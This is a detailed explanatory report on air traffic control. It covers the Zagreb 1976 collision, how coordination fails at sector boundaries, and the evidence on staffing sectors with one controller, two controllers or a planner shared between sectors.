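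For two minutes no controller spoke to the DC-9. Its crew first called Tasić at 10:14:04 and then reported passing 32,500 feet at the beacon. He asked for their altitude again, and they answered 32,700 feet. At 10:14:22 he told them to hold their altitude and warned of an aircraft ahead at 33,500 feet, the altitude his inaccurate radar showed for the Trident. They leveled off at 33,000 feet, the Trident's actual altitude. The two aircraft collided at 10:14:41, killing all 176 people on board both.

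Tasić gave the last instruction in Serbo-Croatian, although the rules required English, so the Trident's crew could not have understood it. This probably made little difference. The exchange began 19 seconds before the collision, and even in English, the crew would have heard about an aircraft 500 feet above their real altitude. It is less clear whether the order to level off made things worse. If the DC-9 had kept climbing at its average rate since 31,000 feet, it would still have been very close to 33,000 feet at 10:14:41. At the faster rate implied by its last two reports, it would have been nearly 400 feet higher.

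The first official report, as quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 YU-AJR, Friday 10 September 1976*, blamed improper air traffic control and faulted both crews for not listening continuously to the right frequency and not keeping a lookout. A court sentenced Tasić, but none of his colleagues, to seven years in prison, and he was free by the end of 1978. A second inquiry, described in The Press' *New report on air disaster* (1982), annulled the first report and put more weight on communication. It found that the DC-9's crew had not made contact on the new frequency after leaving the old one, and that the Trident's crew had not been following the radio traffic.

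### What the boundary caused and what understaffing caused

The sector boundary divided the information about the conflict between two controllers. The middle controller knew that the DC-9 was climbing, but he was not responsible for the traffic at 33,000 feet. Tasić knew about the Trident, but in the last two minutes he had nothing in front of him to show that the DC-9 was climbing toward it. If one controller had been working both layers, the DC-9 would have kept its frequency, code and label, and nobody would have had to ask a busy colleague for permission. But one controller could hardly have handled all that traffic, which is why the center had divided the airspace.

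Understaffing explains why nobody combined the separate pieces of information. According to *Full Story of the Death of Dennis Tann*, the center had 30 staff for traffic that needed at least twice as many, and Tasić was on his third 12-hour day in a row. A second person at the upper console could have answered the assistant's question properly, read the strip and asked about the unlabeled dot. The shift had two people assigned to that console, but the immediate gap arose because one controller was late and a colleague left his seat.

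Most likely, a poor procedure for crossing the boundary created the danger, and thin staffing removed the best chance of catching it. More staff would not have fixed every problem. The middle sector did have an assistant, and the misunderstanding arose in a conversation with him. An extra controller would not have put the arrow on the strip, kept the transponder on or corrected the radar's altitude reading.

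### How often each failure occurs

EUROCONTROL sorted its 22 events by what went wrong with the agreement between sectors.

| What went wrong | Events |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody made the necessary agreement | 6 |
| The agreement was sound, but someone didn't carry it out | 5 |
| The agreement was incomplete or one side misunderstood it | 4 |
| The agreement itself was unsafe | 4 |
| Someone misapplied a standing procedure | 3 |

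It also reports contributing factors, which can overlap. The most common was early transfer of radio contact, in about half of the events. Controllers let aircraft enter the next sector without coordination in about a third of the events, and failed to correct a faulty plan in a similar share. Incomplete or misunderstood agreements contributed to about a quarter.

These figures are better evidence of how boundaries fail than of how often. The 22 events came from published investigations and confidential reports, not a random sample, and four took place over the ocean, where controllers use much larger spacings and slower communications. EUROCONTROL had a broader reason to study the subject. In 2012, it and six air traffic control providers that handle much of Europe's traffic reviewed serious incidents and identified conflicts with adjacent sectors as one of five top safety priorities. Another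 priority was the "blind spot", in which a controller overlooks the closest aircraft, usually when clearing another one to climb or descend, so ordinary missed conflicts remain a serious problem too.

The study gives no failure rate per handoff, so it can't show how much risk a new boundary adds. Leaving a sector whole also has risks. In one of the 22 events, a fast airliner caught up with a slower jet just before the boundary, and the analysis concluded that the controllers should have split the sectors because traffic was so heavy.

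### What the defenses leave uncovered

The oldest defense is a standing agreement, a written rule that fixes the altitudes and routes at which flights cross a boundary. Between two centers, this is usually a letter of agreement. Under one letter, departures from an airport near the boundary crossed it climbing to 23,000 feet, while arrivals crossed at the same point descending to 24,000. This kept the two streams 1,000 feet apart, and controllers had to coordinate by phone only for exceptions.

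Standing agreements help least with those exceptions. Storms push aircraft off the agreed routes, and controllers offer shortcuts and faster climbs because pilots like them. At the airport where the business jet took off, controllers rarely used the standard low departure. Controllers also have to remember which agreement is in force. Four weeks before another event, a sector's departures had begun going through an extra sector. A controller forgot the change and sent a Boeing 737 straight to the sector that used to come next, where a colleague cleared it to climb toward an A319.

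Electronic coordination replaces many of the calls. The computer notifies the next sector of each flight, lets controllers propose, accept or reject the conditions for crossing, and shows on the aircraft's label whether a reply is still due. This would have addressed several of the weak points at Zagreb, where the agreement depended on a nod and a paper strip. EUROCONTROL estimated that electronic coordination could have prevented about half of the events it studied. It does not stop both sides from accepting an unsafe plan, and it relies on people entering the right information. In the case of the 777 and the small jet, a controller had changed the electronic sequence of sectors so that it skipped the one the small jet was about to enter.

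Alerts can catch some of these mistakes. A short-term conflict alert compares the paths of nearby aircraft and warns controllers when two are about to lose separation. Newer versions also use the altitude the pilots have selected, which many aircraft transmit to the ground. EUROCONTROL rated these predictive alerts as the most effective single defense, with the potential to prevent about 60 percent of the events. The selected altitude helped in the case of the 737 that went to the wrong sector. The A319's controller saw the 737's selected altitude change to 23,000 feet and turned the A319 at once, but separation still fell to 3.2 nautical miles and 300 feet.

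An alert helps only if its settings cover the situation and it reaches someone who can act on it in time. In one of the 22 events, two aircraft came within 3.7 nautical miles and 800 feet of each other without triggering an alert, and the system was working as designed. A planner found the second aircraft by chance when he moved a label that had been covering it on his screen.

Longer-range tools look 20 to 30 minutes ahead, but they usually start from the flight plan, so they can miss a conflict when an aircraft has left its route and nobody has updated the computer. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection with Adjacent Sectors* also lists alerts for aircraft that are failing to meet the agreed conditions for entering or leaving a sector. In one event, controllers planned for a B-1 bomber to climb quickly over a sector but didn't tell that sector's controller. The heavy aircraft climbed at only about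 500 feet a minute and stayed in the sector's airspace, where it met a Boeing 737. An alert could have shown early that the bomber would miss its agreed altitude, but it could not have helped with the aircraft in the earlier examples that had no agreed conditions.

EUROCONTROL recommended combining predictive alerts and electronic coordination with two controller habits. One is checking the display, the flight data and existing agreements before every clearance, which analysts judged might have prevented about 30 percent of the events. The other is using standard wording with call signs, which they judged might have prevented about 25 percent. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together.

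If all of this fails, the aircraft's own collision avoidance system still works regardless of sector boundaries. Only the 737 carried one, and its crew followed the instruction to descend while the B-1 passed within 3 nautical miles and 600 feet of it.

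## What a second controller adds to a sector

Adding a second controller to a sector avoids the new boundary that a split would create. The second controller can take over some of the executive controller's tasks, solve problems before they reach the executive, and notice what the executive has missed. A pair can have one of these benefits without the others, and the evidence for each is different, though people often treat them as a single benefit.

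### How the pair divides the work

The executive talks to pilots, and the planner deals mostly with the planners of neighboring sectors, by telephone, through the computer or across the desk. The executive works mainly on the next five to ten minutes, while the planner looks further ahead, often at aircraft that won't enter the sector for at least ten minutes.

Suppose two airliners are due to enter East High from different sides at 36,000 feet, on paths that will cross 15 minutes from now. A planner who notices can ask the controllers still handling one of the aircraft to deliver it 2,000 feet lower. If they agree, the conflict is resolved before either crew calls East High. Otherwise, the executive has to resolve it by radio.

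The planner also listens to the frequency and may catch a pilot reading back the wrong altitude. The executive can see what the planner has agreed with other sectors and can object to anything that would cause trouble later. In the European pair, as Martins and colleagues describe it, the planner also helps with immediate traffic problems when the executive needs it.

### Standing pairs and pairs on demand

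European en route centers normally plan for two controllers per sector. They use two wherever possible, even when one could handle the traffic, according to Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*. US centers typically assign one controller to a sector when traffic is light and steady, and add people as it grows.

The American practice frees people in quiet hours, but the second controller tends to arrive when the first has the least time to explain anything. A newly added radar associate has to catch up on traffic that a European planner would already have watched build up and partly arranged.

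No study seems to compare error rates with one and two controllers in real operations. A simple count of errors would be misleading anyway, because US supervisors add the second controller when a sector is getting difficult. Pairs would therefore have more errors than controllers working alone, even if every pair were safer than one person in the same traffic.

### Taking tasks off the executive

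A planner can take over telephone calls, record keeping and some of the handoff work, but not the radio. In stopwatch measurements by Robertson and colleagues, keyboard steps took only 5.0 of the 10.8 seconds per handoff, and radio calls took the rest.

The workload equation gives a rough estimate of how much capacity a planner adds, although its values describe a whole sector rather than the executive alone. With the 2007 values, relieving the executive of five seconds of work per aircraft raises the example sector's capacity from 16.2 aircraft to 17.3, or 7 percent. If the planner could somehow take over everything except conflicts, capacity would rise to 23.4, a gain of about 45 percent.

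Planning research has assumed a larger gain. Hunger and colleagues cite 2009 work by Tien and Hoffman that put the gain from a second controller at 60 percent. For the equation to give 60 percent, the planner would have to take over all the other work and also cut the executive's conflict work by 18 percent. So either the assumption is too high or much of a planner's value comes from preventing conflicts.

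The best evidence for this benefit comes from accidents and near misses in which it was absent, such as Zagreb and the near collision the NTSB described in 1976. These cases show that overload is dangerous, but not how much overload a planner removes.

### Solving problems earlier

Planners can sometimes resolve a conflict with a single exchange by changing an aircraft's altitude before it enters the sector, while resolving it inside the sector takes several radio calls and a period of close watching. But predictions are less reliable further ahead, so a planner who acts early will also change some flights to prevent conflicts that would never have happened. Each unnecessary change makes work for a neighboring controller and may burn extra fuel.

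There is little evidence that planners solve problems earlier. *The Effects of Workload and Decision Support Automation* (Bailey, Willems and Peterson, 2001) summarizes a field study that gives a hint that they do. Over three days at a US en route center, trained observers coded 24 hours of communication between radar controllers and their data-side partners. About 40 percent concerned traffic situations, such as conflicts and spacing, 15 percent concerned routes, and only 1 percent concerned approvals from other sectors. Unprompted statements made up 56 percent of the data-side controllers' communication, compared with 30 percent for the radar controllers, who more often gave answers.

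So the second controller did more than relay telephone messages. The pattern fits someone looking ahead and raising problems, but the observers counted topics and did not measure how long before a conflict somebody mentioned it. They also chose the busiest sectors.

### A second pair of eyes

A planner is more likely to miss a conflict that the executive has also missed, because they look at the same flight data, share the same expectations and may be busy at the same moment. Suppose each misses one conflict in 1,000. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss only one in a million. If the planner instead misses one in ten of the conflicts that the executive misses, the pair misses one in 10,000, which is ten times better than one person but a hundred times worse than if their misses were independent.

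No published research appears to have measured the real figure. In the EUROCONTROL events described earlier, planners sometimes rescued the situation and sometimes helped cause the problem. But a collection of incidents leaves out every case in which a planner spoke up in time to prevent one, so it probably understates how useful a second controller is.

### What a pair costs

Two controllers working a sector together have to talk to each other. In a simulation with eight pairs of US controllers, Bailey and colleagues coded 3,194 exchanges under two traffic levels and with different planning tools. Heavier traffic did not significantly change the total number of exchanges, but it increased talk about specific aircraft and altitude changes. Pairs therefore can't count on saving time by talking less when they are busy. In the earlier field study, 30 percent of exchanges combined words with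 gestures, so the two controllers also need to be able to see each other.

It can also be unclear which controller should do a task. Because the two US controllers share responsibility for separation, each may assume that the other is making a call. US data from January 1998 to October 2000 include 135 en route errors in which poor coordination contributed to a loss of separation. Of these, 40 involved coordination within a single position, mainly between the two controllers. Those 40 are a small share of the 1,515 errors that the FAA recorded across all types of facility, but they are probably an undercount, because nobody taped what the two controllers said to each other and investigators had to rely on the controllers' memories.

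The third drawback is that controllers may trust a check that nobody made. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms. Controllers left more unsaid and used more shortcuts with familiar, experienced colleagues, but were more formal with newcomers and made their intentions explicit. They also kept track of how busy their colleagues were so that they knew when to interrupt.

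Much of this makes teams faster, and Procter and Rouncefield treat it as a skill. But the habits that let an executive leave things unsaid also make it easy to assume that an experienced planner has looked at something when the planner hasn't. A controller working alone can't make this mistake, because there is no planner to rely on.

### The German single-controller experiment

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested whether one controller with better tools could do the work of a pair. In autumn 2023, seven controllers from Germany and Austria worked simulated traffic in Braunschweig. All were men, with an average of 8.6 years of experience. Six worked in pairs, and the seventh worked with an expert. The simulation used a real sector over northwest Germany, above 24,500 feet, that was new to the participants.

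Hunger and colleagues used a 2 × 2 within-subjects design, in which the same people worked under both kinds of staffing and both levels of traffic, so that differences in skill would matter less. Traffic was at 40 or 80 percent of the sector's declared capacity, the most aircraft the center allows in it over a set period. Each run lasted an hour, and the analysis used 47 minutes of it.

The pairs used a standard system and the radio. The single controller had six additional tools:

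- Attention guidance highlighted aircraft with a conflict in the next five minutes and certain other problems.
- Auto-coordination accepted requests from other sectors if they created no conflict.
- A timeline showed when each aircraft would leave the sector, on what conditions, and which traffic might block it.
- A shaded map showed where traffic would be dense.
- Sounds announced events such as new arrivals and altitude changes still to be made.
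- A route tool proposed conflict-free paths on request.

The single controller could also send common instructions to every aircraft as text, by data link, instead of speaking them.

| | Pair, 40% traffic | One controller, 40% | Pair, 80% traffic | One controller, 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Separation infringements, all runs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft leaving at a wrong altitude, per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
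| Time spent speaking to pilots, per run | 395 s | 48 s | 608 s | 55 s |

To allow for imprecise altitude readings, the analysts counted a separation infringement only if the vertical gap was below 800 feet, instead of the usual 1,000. This excluded seven cases, five of them in single-controller runs, in which the gap was at least 988 feet.

None of the 14 single-controller runs had an infringement, which is encouraging, but the difference from the pairs was not statistically significant. The pairs also did much worse than controllers do in real operations. The people playing pilots and neighboring controllers were told not to correct mistakes, while real ones would have called to ask what was going on.

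The results for workload are mixed. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5 every three minutes, and the average was 2.4, between "relaxed" and "comfortable", with no significant difference between one controller and two. Controllers working alone answered these prompts faster, after 6.6 seconds on average against 8.3 for those in pairs. Hunger and colleagues suggest that this could mean a lower workload, or that members of a pair were talking to each other when the prompt appeared. In questionnaires after the runs, however, controllers working alone reported slightly higher workload.

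The main objective measure of situational awareness, meaning how well a controller understands the traffic and where it is heading, was the number of aircraft that left at an altitude other than the agreed one. With nobody controlling the traffic, that number was 16 in light traffic and 27 in heavy traffic. The differences between one controller and two were small and not significant, though single controllers did a little worse in light traffic, when they had time to spare. The tools did not highlight a missed exit altitude, and Hunger and colleagues note that a planner could have caught it. The difference may be a small sign that a second controller helps catch errors.

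Total flight distance hardly changed, falling by 0.04 percent in heavy traffic and rising by 0.01 percent in light traffic. Estimated fuel use changed much more, falling by 1.2 percent in heavy traffic and rising by 2.2 percent in light traffic, which is hard to reconcile with such small changes in distance.

The main difficulty is that staffing and equipment changed together. No runs had a pair using the new tools or a single controller using the old ones. Hunger and colleagues consider the data link the main source of the benefit, and it would help a pair too. The experiment therefore compares two complete ways of working and can't show how much the second controller contributes.

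### Where the 40 percent comes from

If a pair of controllers can handle 60 aircraft an hour, each accounts for 30. A single controller with 80 percent of the pair's capacity handles 48, which is 60 percent more per person. Hunger and colleagues then put the possible gain in cost efficiency at 40 percent, assuming all the traffic still needs a controller. They don't explain how they get this figure, but it is close to the saving in working time. Handling 60 aircraft an hour would take 1.25 single controllers instead of two, or 37.5 percent fewer controller hours.

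They call the calculation purely theoretical. It leaves out the cost of the tools and treats each person in a pair as handling half the aircraft, although both deal with all of them. It also credits the new system with work that one person could already do without it. If Tien and Hoffman's assumption is right, an unaided controller can handle 62.5 percent of a pair's traffic, so raising that to 80 percent is a gain of 28 percent.

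### What the experiment did not test

The runs included scripted problems, such as a sick passenger, a diverted flight and a data link failure. They did not include storms, strong winds, military activity or a breakdown of the support tools, all of which Hunger and colleagues list as open questions. A second controller might matter most in these untested conditions.

It also didn't test neighboring sectors that depend on each other. Actors played the neighbors, and the planner's job was simpler than usual, with only a limited set of electronic requests. Today two planners can usually settle a difficult request between sectors, but if every sector had one controller, the two people settling it would both also be talking to pilots.

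*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) reports a second trial, which tested twelve controllers in heavier traffic, at two levels above 80 percent of capacity. Workload ratings again did not differ significantly between one controller and two, but the single controllers answered the prompts more slowly, the reverse of the 2023 result. Either the prompts are a poor measure or working alone gets harder as a sector fills up, and the second explanation seems at least as likely.

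An earlier Hungarian trial by Martins and colleagues removed both the planners and the sectors. Ten controllers each did both jobs for their own aircraft throughout the upper airspace, in place of five pairs working five sectors. In medium traffic, they rated their own situational awareness at 4.8 on average, against 5.5 for the pairs, though their average rose to 5.1 by the third run. The difference may be due to the loss of fixed sectors as well as the loss of the planner.

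### Can software replace the planner?

In the late 1980s French researchers began developing software for this kind of work, called ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer). They studied how controllers reason about traffic and built a filter that picked out the aircraft relevant to a given problem, along with an agenda of upcoming problems. Both controllers could use the agenda to divide their work, so ERATO supported the pair rather than replacing one of them. The researchers tried it with working controllers in the 1990s, and France put tools based on it into service in the 2010s.

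The case for going further and removing the planner has five premises.

**Most coordination is routine.** Many requests between sectors create no conflict, and a computer can accept them at once. This is the best-supported premise. But these requests took a human planner the least effort. The remaining requests need negotiation, and many arrive at once when storms close a route. The computer's conflict check also relies on flight data that somebody may have failed to update, as in several of the EUROCONTROL events.

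**The executive will have time for the remaining work.** In a 47-minute run at 80 percent of capacity, data link cut speaking time from about ten minutes to one. That saving depends on every aircraft having the equipment and on pilots answering text about as fast as speech. Hunger and colleagues put the usual response time for data link today at two minutes. Controllers therefore still need the radio for urgent instructions, so data link saves them less time when they are most pressed.

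In ordinary traffic, it is becoming realistic for software to look ahead as well as a planner can. AI agents already come close to human performance in routine scenarios, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), though certified use remains a long way off. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) describes simulations in which a human and a digital controller together managed up to 25 percent more traffic than the sector's official maximum. But routine scenarios are where a planner is easiest to do without. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that no system in operation automated controllers' decisions as of January 2026, so there is no record from real traffic of how such software handles non-routine scenarios.

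**Software can do some of a second controller's checking.** A conflict alert doesn't get tired or distracted, and it checks every pair of aircraft all the time, which no planner can do. But it covers only what its designers included, and the missed exit altitudes in light traffic show what can happen outside that range. A planner may also notice that the executive is overloaded or has misunderstood a pilot. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield observed had learned from experience when to double-check their tools, and they had been trained never to rely on tools alone. Without a planner, the executive has to do all of that double-checking.

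The weakest premise is that one person can cope when the software fails. On Tien and Hoffman's assumption, a controller working at 80 percent of capacity when the tools stop has 28 percent more traffic than an unaided person can handle. The aircraft can't wait while a colleague sits down and gets a briefing. Diedrich (2026), in *Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen*, studies the related problem of how DLR's digital controller should hand an aircraft back to the human. A center could keep traffic low enough for one unaided person, but that would give up most of the gain. It could also keep spare controllers nearby, ready to take over, but would have to count their hours in the cost.

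## One planner for two or more executive controllers

A center can also keep the planner but have that person work for two or more executive controllers, each with a separate sector and radio frequency. Europe developed this kind of multi-sector planning in SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research), its program for modernizing air traffic control. SESAR calls the basic version 1P-2T, for one planner and two "tactical" (executive) controllers in adjacent sectors. The extension to any number of executives is 1P-nT. The planner whom Smith, Brasil and colleagues tested at NASA had a different job, managing the flow of traffic through several sectors.

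The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs the program, says sharing a planner between two sectors becomes realistic once flight data is electronic and the planner can try out a change on the screen before making it. SESAR calls its finished results "solutions", and 1P-2T is Solution 63.

### What happens at the internal boundary

In the invented day described earlier, one planner takes over both western sectors at 10:30. Suppose the boundary between West Low and West High is at 30,000 feet, and the crew of an airliner climbing through West Low wants to reach 36,000.

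When each sector has its own planner and executive, West Low's planner proposes where and at what altitude the airliner will enter West High, and West High's planner accepts or asks for a change. Until they agree, West Low's executive has to keep the aircraft below the boundary.

Under 1P-2T, one planner checks the airliner against the traffic in both sectors, chooses the conditions for the crossing and enters them in the computer for both executives to see. West Low's executive then delivers the airliner as planned and hands it off, but needs West High's approval to do anything else. The *Final Project Report* on SESAR's en route team research keeps these coordinated boundaries in its 1P-2T work. The deployment objective on the eATM Portal, the online version of Europe's master plan for air traffic management, describes entry and exit coordination as unnecessary inside the shared planner's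 airspace. These descriptions are compatible if the second refers to negotiation between planners, which a single planner doesn't need. The executives still need a common plan for the crossing.

A later idea, collaborative control, also removes the prior agreement. The eATM Portal defines it as coordination by exception rather than by procedure. West Low's executive could clear the airliner straight to 36,000 feet and would contact West High only if other traffic was in the way. The crew would get one climb instruction instead of two and would not have to level off below the boundary.

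A shared planner should prevent some of the boundary failures described earlier, such as two planners understanding the word "after" differently. At Zagreb, a planner for both the middle and upper sectors could have seen that the DC-9's climb crossed the Trident's altitude. But a shared planner's mistake affects both sectors, and there is no second planner to object to it. The boundaries with all the other sectors also stay the same.

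Collaborative control is riskier because controllers inside the shared airspace routinely let aircraft enter the next sector without coordination, a common factor in EUROCONTROL's events. Safety then depends on the executive or the software detecting the cases that do need coordination, such as a climb that will affect an aircraft on another controller's frequency.

### Why the layout of the sectors matters

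A shared planner's extra work depends on how many flights cross the boundary between the sectors. Suppose 60 flights an hour pass through two sectors in a line. If each sector has its own planner, each planner handles 60 entries and 60 exits an hour, or 120 crossings. A planner shared between the sectors handles 60 entries, 60 internal crossings and 60 exits, or 180 crossings, which is 50% more rather than double. If the internal crossings need no prior agreement, the shared planner's load falls to 120.

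The same count gives a very different result for two adjacent sectors that each handle 60 flights an hour, with no flights passing between them.

| Layout | Each planner in full pairs | Shared planner, internal coordination kept | Shared planner, internal coordination removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sectors in a line | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Three sectors in a line | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Two sectors side by side | 120 | 240 | 240 |

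For sectors in a line, collaborative control keeps the planner's boundary work constant however many executives there are, so it suits 1P-nT well. It doesn't help with parallel sectors that exchange no traffic. Some internal crossings will always need discussion, so the real figures lie between the last two columns. The count also leaves out the search for conflicts, which grows with the traffic the planner has to watch.

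### The tools each version needs

For 1P-2T, the planner needs to see and change the flight data of both sectors. According to the eATM Portal, the purpose is to deal with potentially critical situations before they reach the executives and to smooth the traffic that flows between them. "What-if" tools let the planner test a different altitude or route and see which conflicts it would create. The eATM Portal also says that the planner's workload stays comfortable only with better planning tools when the executives' traffic is "not especially low".

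In 1P-nT, the system has to connect one planner role to several executive roles and let a center change who is responsible for what. Under collaborative control, conflict checks also have to follow the executives' actual clearances across the internal boundary, because there may be no agreed crossing altitude to start from.

Staff need training in the new procedures, and centers may need to rearrange workstations. The eATM Portal lists workplace layout among the changes because the shared planner communicates with more people. Paired controllers often gesture as they talk, so a planner seated beside one executive and across the room from the other would probably serve the first one better.

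### The London test

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, tested the 1P-2T team in simulations of several groups of sectors from its London Area Control Centre. According to the *Final Project Report*, this was a full-scale exercise at stage V3 of Europe's validation method, the last research stage before industry develops a product. The executives used iFACTS, a set of tools that predict aircraft paths and were already in full operation at the center, and NATS added new support tools for the planner.

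The exercise therefore tested a shared planner with better equipment, in a center whose executives also had advanced tools, so it is weaker evidence for centers without those tools. Such simulations are also too short to measure how often a rare mistake happens. If a team misses one conflict in 10,000, a few hundred hours of simulation will probably not include a miss.

### Terminal airspace

In terminal airspace, the busy area around large airports, nearly all aircraft are climbing or descending, so they cross boundaries at many altitudes. SESAR tried collaborative control there with one planner supporting several executive controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), prepared by NATS and the Spanish provider ENAIRE, describes the work as the first real-time simulation of the concept with system support.

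The controllers' feedback supported both expected benefits. Executives needed fewer clearances to get an aircraft to the edge of the sector, which can save fuel, and one planner could support several executives, which can save staff. Because the concept was still immature, the researchers used only qualitative methods and assessed only whether it was feasible and acceptable. Controllers' finding it workable in a simulation is a good reason to develop it, but their opinions don't show how much fuel or staff time it saves, or whether it is as safe as having two planners agree on each crossing.

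### En route airspace

En route research took smaller steps. The *Final Project Report* treats the team with several executives as an extension of 1P-2T. In SESAR's next phase, project PJ.10-01a covered 1P-nT, while PJ.10-01c continued from the terminal simulation and covered collaborative control.

A third project, PJ.10-W2-70, combined the two ideas for en route airspace. Its funding call, on the European Union's research database CORDIS, describes a planner who covers two or more executives and can move the boundaries between their sectors to balance their workloads. If West High filled up while West Low was quiet, for example, the planner could raise the boundary to give West Low more of the traffic. The call also allowed for the earlier phase not finishing the work on multi-sector planning.

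In 1P-2T, a planner who sees that one executive is overloaded can only change the flights. Movable boundaries let the planner adjust the airspace too, but they give the planner another task at the busiest time. Each move can change which executive is responsible for aircraft already in the air, so both executives have to know exactly when the move takes effect.

### How far centers have adopted it

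Adoption has been slow. The eATM Portal gives the end of 2016 as the target for the first 1P-2T operations and the end of 2020 for full operation. The *ATM Master Plan Level 3 Implementation Report 2022* (2022) found no progress in the previous two years. Ireland, the only country with work under way, was halfway through, and six others had plans. If all the plans held, 13 countries would have the arrangement by 2030.

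Ireland and the six with plans make only seven countries, so about six others had presumably finished already. Those figures are from 2022, and plans may have changed since. They also cover only whether a country has introduced the arrangement, not how many hours a day its supervisors use it.

In Europe, 1P-2T is an optional "local" objective with no common deadline, so each provider can decide whether the saving justifies new tools, training and procedures. Many might hesitate, perhaps partly because of the staffing arithmetic.

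### Four people or three

Two sectors need four controllers if each has its own executive controller and planner, and three if they share a planner. Sharing reduces the number of controllers by 25 percent, and if the sectors can still take the same traffic, the traffic per controller rises by 33 percent.

When n executives share one planner, their n sectors need n + 1 controllers instead of 2n. Twelve sectors need 24 controllers in full pairs, 18 with one planner for every two executives, 16 with one for every three, and 15 with one for every four. Sharing each planner between two executives therefore frees six controllers, but adding a third executive to each planner frees only two more. Sharing planners can never save more than half the staff, because every sector still needs an executive.

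The saving also depends on how much traffic each sector can still take. With three people in place of four, traffic per person rises only if the sectors keep more than 75 percent of their capacity. Tien and Hoffman's assumption about second controllers implies that a person working alone can handle 62.5 percent of a pair's traffic. If half a planner provides half the benefit, each sector keeps about 81 percent of its capacity, and traffic per person rises by 8 percent, compared with 33 percent if no capacity were lost. On the same assumption, controllers with no planner would handle 25 percent more traffic per person than pairs do. The reason to share a planner rather than have none is therefore to have someone who looks ahead, negotiates with other sectors and catches mistakes.

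But sharing a planner weakens that last benefit. In the earlier illustration, the planner caught nine out of ten of the executive's misses, and one conflict in 10,000 got past both. A planner who attends to each sector half the time, and catches nothing in the other sector meanwhile, would catch only 45 percent of the misses, and about one conflict in 1,800 would get past both. This estimate is pessimistic because most conflicts develop over several minutes, so the planner can turn back to the sector in time. If a pilot reads back the wrong altitude while the planner is listening to the other frequency, the planner is less likely to catch the error.

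### When both sectors get busy at once

A shared planner may have enough time on average and still be overloaded when both sectors are busy. Suppose planning for one sector takes 25 percent of a person's time in quiet hours and 50 percent at the peak, and a planner should not be busy more than 80 percent of the time. One planner can handle a quiet sector and a busy one, which together take 75 percent, but two busy sectors would take 100 percent, so each needs its own planner.

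If two sectors each have four peak hours in a 12-hour day, staffing both with full pairs takes 48 controller-hours. Sharing a planner reduces this to 36 hours (a 25 percent saving) if the peaks never overlap, 38 hours (21 percent) if they overlap for two hours, and 40 hours (17 percent) if they coincide completely.

Those are hours at a position, but a center pays for whole shifts. The fourth controller, if needed for four hours, usually has to be at work for the rest of the shift too. The other eight hours save money only if the controller can relieve colleagues, train or work another sector. Six sectors in three groups of two need 12 people with full pairs and nine with shared planners. One spare planner can cover all three groups if they peak at different times, for a total of ten, but if they all peak together, the center needs 12 people again.

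The sectors best suited to sharing a planner are likely to peak together. Sectors in a line handle many of the same flights, one after the other. If a rush lasts an hour and aircraft take 20 minutes to cross the first sector, the two sectors are busy together for 40 minutes. Stacked sectors often serve the same morning departures. A large storm can disrupt both sectors and bring a burst of requests from pilots just when the standing agreements no longer suit the traffic.

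More executives make the problem harder. The next table assumes that planning work in each sector follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one third of the average. It gives the highest average load per sector that keeps a planner's total load below 80 percent for 95 percent of the time.

| Executives per planner | Controllers for 12 sectors | Highest average load per sector, independent peaks | Highest average load per sector, coinciding peaks |
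| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 18 | 29% | 26% |
| 3 | 16 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 15 | 16% | 13% |

When peaks are independent, a busy spell in one sector often overlaps with a quiet spell in another, so a planner with four sectors can handle an average total load of 63 percent. When the peaks coincide, the total stays at 52 percent for any number of sectors. In either case, moving from two executives per planner to three requires cutting the planning work in each sector by about a third, and frees two more people out of 18.

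### Returning to full pairs

The eATM Portal's description of 1P-2T includes flexible allocation of roles, so a center can share a planner for part of the day and use full pairs for the rest. The decision to share a planner should depend on the planner's expected workload across both sectors, which can be too high even when the aircraft count in each sector is acceptable. If both sectors are at 60 percent of capacity, neither executive is near the limit, but the planner has more work than a single full sector would bring.

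A workable rule would be to add the second planner whenever the forecast puts the shared planner above, say, 70 percent, and to return to sharing only once the forecast stays below 55 percent for the next hour. The gap prevents repeated changes when traffic hovers around one level. Full pairs should return during storms, airspace closures or failures of the planning tools, regardless of the forecast, because each flight then takes longer to plan.

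The second planner also has to arrive early. If a rush will reach the sectors at 08:00, the first planner is already working on those flights at 07:45, so the second needs to be briefed before then. If the supervisor waits until the executives look busy, an overloaded planner will have to stop and brief a colleague. The change otherwise causes fairly little disruption, since the sectors keep their boundaries and frequencies and the pilots notice nothing.

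If no fourth controller is available, the supervisor has to limit the traffic before the rush arrives. The executives can take back some of the planning, but they will be busy at the same time.

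## A planner for the traffic flow of several sectors

A flow planner reroutes flights or changes their altitudes while they are still half an hour or more away, to try to give controllers fewer aircraft or simpler traffic. A planner shared between two sectors instead helps controllers handle the traffic that arrives. NASA tested both jobs in simulations between 2006 and 2010, and France has put a version of the flow planner's job into service.

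### Between the sector and the traffic managers

Each US center has a traffic management unit, whose traffic managers oversee the flow of traffic through the whole center and coordinate with other centers. Smith, Prevot and colleagues (2011), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multi-Sector Planning*, argue that neither traffic managers nor controllers are well placed to solve a problem 20 to 90 minutes ahead. Traffic managers have limited means of changing a flight's path. A sector's controllers see too small an area and too short a period, and often they aren't yet talking to the aircraft that will cause the problem.

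| Who | How far ahead | How much airspace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive controller | 5 to 10 minutes | One sector |
| Planner controller | 10 minutes or more | One sector, or two or more if shared |
| Area supervisor | Up to 30 minutes | One area |
| Flow planner | 30 to 60 minutes, mainly 30 to 45 | Several sectors |
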